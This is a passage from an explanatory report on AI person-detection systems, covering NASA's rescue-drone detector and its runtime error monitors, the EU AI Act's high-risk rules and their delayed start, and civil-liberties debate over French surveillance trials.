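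NASA made 30 test flights to collect training data in early 2024, flying over a grassy field and a concrete path in Virginia at heights of mostly 50 to 200 feet. A crash-test dummy stood in for a patient on 16 flights, and four volunteers took part in the other 14. The researchers also staged a bicycle crash and a wrecked campsite. Ordinary detectors struggled with these scenes. As the drone flew past the campsite, one detector's label switched back and forth between "kite" and "person". The label for a man who stood and waved for help alternated between standing and lying down, because the software had no category for waving. A dispatcher could have sent help based on a wrong label, although the changing labels did not affect steering as those in Uber's test car did.

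Slagel, Lehman and colleagues (2025), in *Aerial AId Closeout Report*, describe a set of automatic checks, called monitors, that run alongside the detector. If a monitor finds a result suspicious, the system hands it to something more trustworthy, which for now would be a person. The researchers proposed several monitors:

- One compares the size of a box with the drone's height. With a 65° camera and a frame 1920 pixels wide, a box 100 pixels long at 300 feet covers about 6 m of ground, so it cannot contain just one person.
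- Another looks for labels that keep changing, or for a person who appears in only a few frames.
- A third compares the posture label with the positions of the joints, which a second model estimates. In one example, the label was "walking" but the joints suggested someone lying down.
- A fourth checks whether the image is washed out by too much light.

The working prototype used a different kind of monitor. It trained small networks to predict how reliable each detection was from features such as blur, shadow and box size over the last ten frames. One network predicted the score

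CC = IoU × 1(correct label)

where IoU is the area shared by the detector's box and the true box, divided by their combined area. The second factor is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. A box with an IoU of 0.8 around a real pedestrian scores 0.8, and a box around a rock labelled "pedestrian" scores 0 however neatly it fits. In use nobody knows the true box, so the network has to estimate the score. The screen then shows doubtful labels in red and reliable ones in green.

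In one published image, the detector labelled a restaurant sign as a pedestrian. The researchers don't report how many such errors the monitors caught, or how many real people the monitors wrongly marked as doubtful. They had implemented only a few monitors when the project ended, and none for the posture software. They warn that their detectors were trained on too little varied data for use in the field.

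A more basic limit is that nearly all the monitors check only boxes the detector has already drawn. They may catch a sign labelled as a person, but they have no box to check if the detector misses an unconscious patient. Only monitors that assess the whole image, such as the one for excess light, could warn that the detector may be missing people. A body-sized boulder labelled as a person would also pass the size check and keep a steady label.

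NASA's researchers also proved mathematically when this kind of arrangement is safe. The system must start in a safe state. While the monitor allows the main software to run, that software must keep the system safe and leave it in a condition from which the fallback can take over. The fallback must then be able to keep it safe indefinitely. For a drone that must stay inside a boundary, a monitor can measure the distance to the boundary and switch in time. The proof is of little help against missed patients, because it is much harder to monitor whether every patient in view has a box. A program that could check this would itself have to locate the patients.

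### What the EU AI Act will require

Apart from its bans, the strictest rules in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to uses it classes as "high-risk". Annex III lists these uses, including systems that public authorities use in border control to detect, recognise or identify people, except when checking travel documents. Because the entry includes the word "detect", it covers a border tower that only distinguishes a person from a deer. The list also includes systems that set priorities for sending emergency services or sort patients by urgency, so software like NASA's would probably count if a European ambulance service used it. Software that only counts a crowd or spots a trespasser in a station, without identifying anyone, does not clearly fall under any entry.

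A maker can also argue that a listed system is exempt because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This argument is weaker than it looks for a border detector whose alerts always go to a person, because an alert can still send armed officers to someone, as happened in Baltimore County.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently, but it sets no minimum precision or recall. The maker must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is, how it measured this, and any known circumstances that may affect performance. For a border tower, these could include fog, snow or livestock. Outsiders may still be unable to learn the error rates, because the instructions go to the authority that uses the system and the Act places the registration of border systems in a non-public part of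 the EU database.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. The software in the French operators' trial did not mark the part of the image that had triggered an alert. RATP would have liked such a mark, while SNCF preferred its staff to judge the whole image without that influence. A mark makes the output easier to interpret, but some of the experiments on reviewers suggest that it may also make a false alarm more persuasive. The Act leaves this choice to makers and users.

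None of these duties applies to border detection yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so some existing towers could operate for years without meeting the accuracy rules.

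### When accuracy is not the objection

Better detection benefits the people in view. Fewer false alarms mean fewer stops like the one at Kenwood High School, and someone who falls onto a railway track is more likely to get help if the software rarely misses a fall. SNCF sets up a security perimeter around an average of 14,000 abandoned objects a year, so software that reliably recognised harmless ones could spare many passengers a delay.

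Critics of the French trial objected to the surveillance itself. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net called for a ban in its *Dossier VSA* (2023), a briefing for members of parliament. It argued that nobody could show such monitoring to be necessary or proportionate for the Olympics, and it opposed legalising the software one use at a time. On this view, even a perfect detector would be no improvement, because people may behave differently in public when they know that software is analysing their movements.

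Greater accuracy could make surveillance more extensive. In Cannes, false alarms limited how many cameras one officer could supervise. A detector that produced a tenth as many false alarms would let that officer supervise many more cameras. Unless the law limits the number of cameras and the events they may be used to detect, an authority could use the improvement to expand monitoring instead of reducing mistaken stops.

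The committee found that the French trial did not infringe civil liberties in its design or operation. The software used no facial recognition, and the law limited it to certain events and purposes. But RATP staff wanted to use it permanently in some places, to detect fights, and to follow individuals without biometric analysis, and one employee hoped it could pick out unlicensed street vendors. The law allowed none of these uses. The staff's suggestions are not evidence of misuse, but they lend some support to critics' fear that use of the software will gradually expand.
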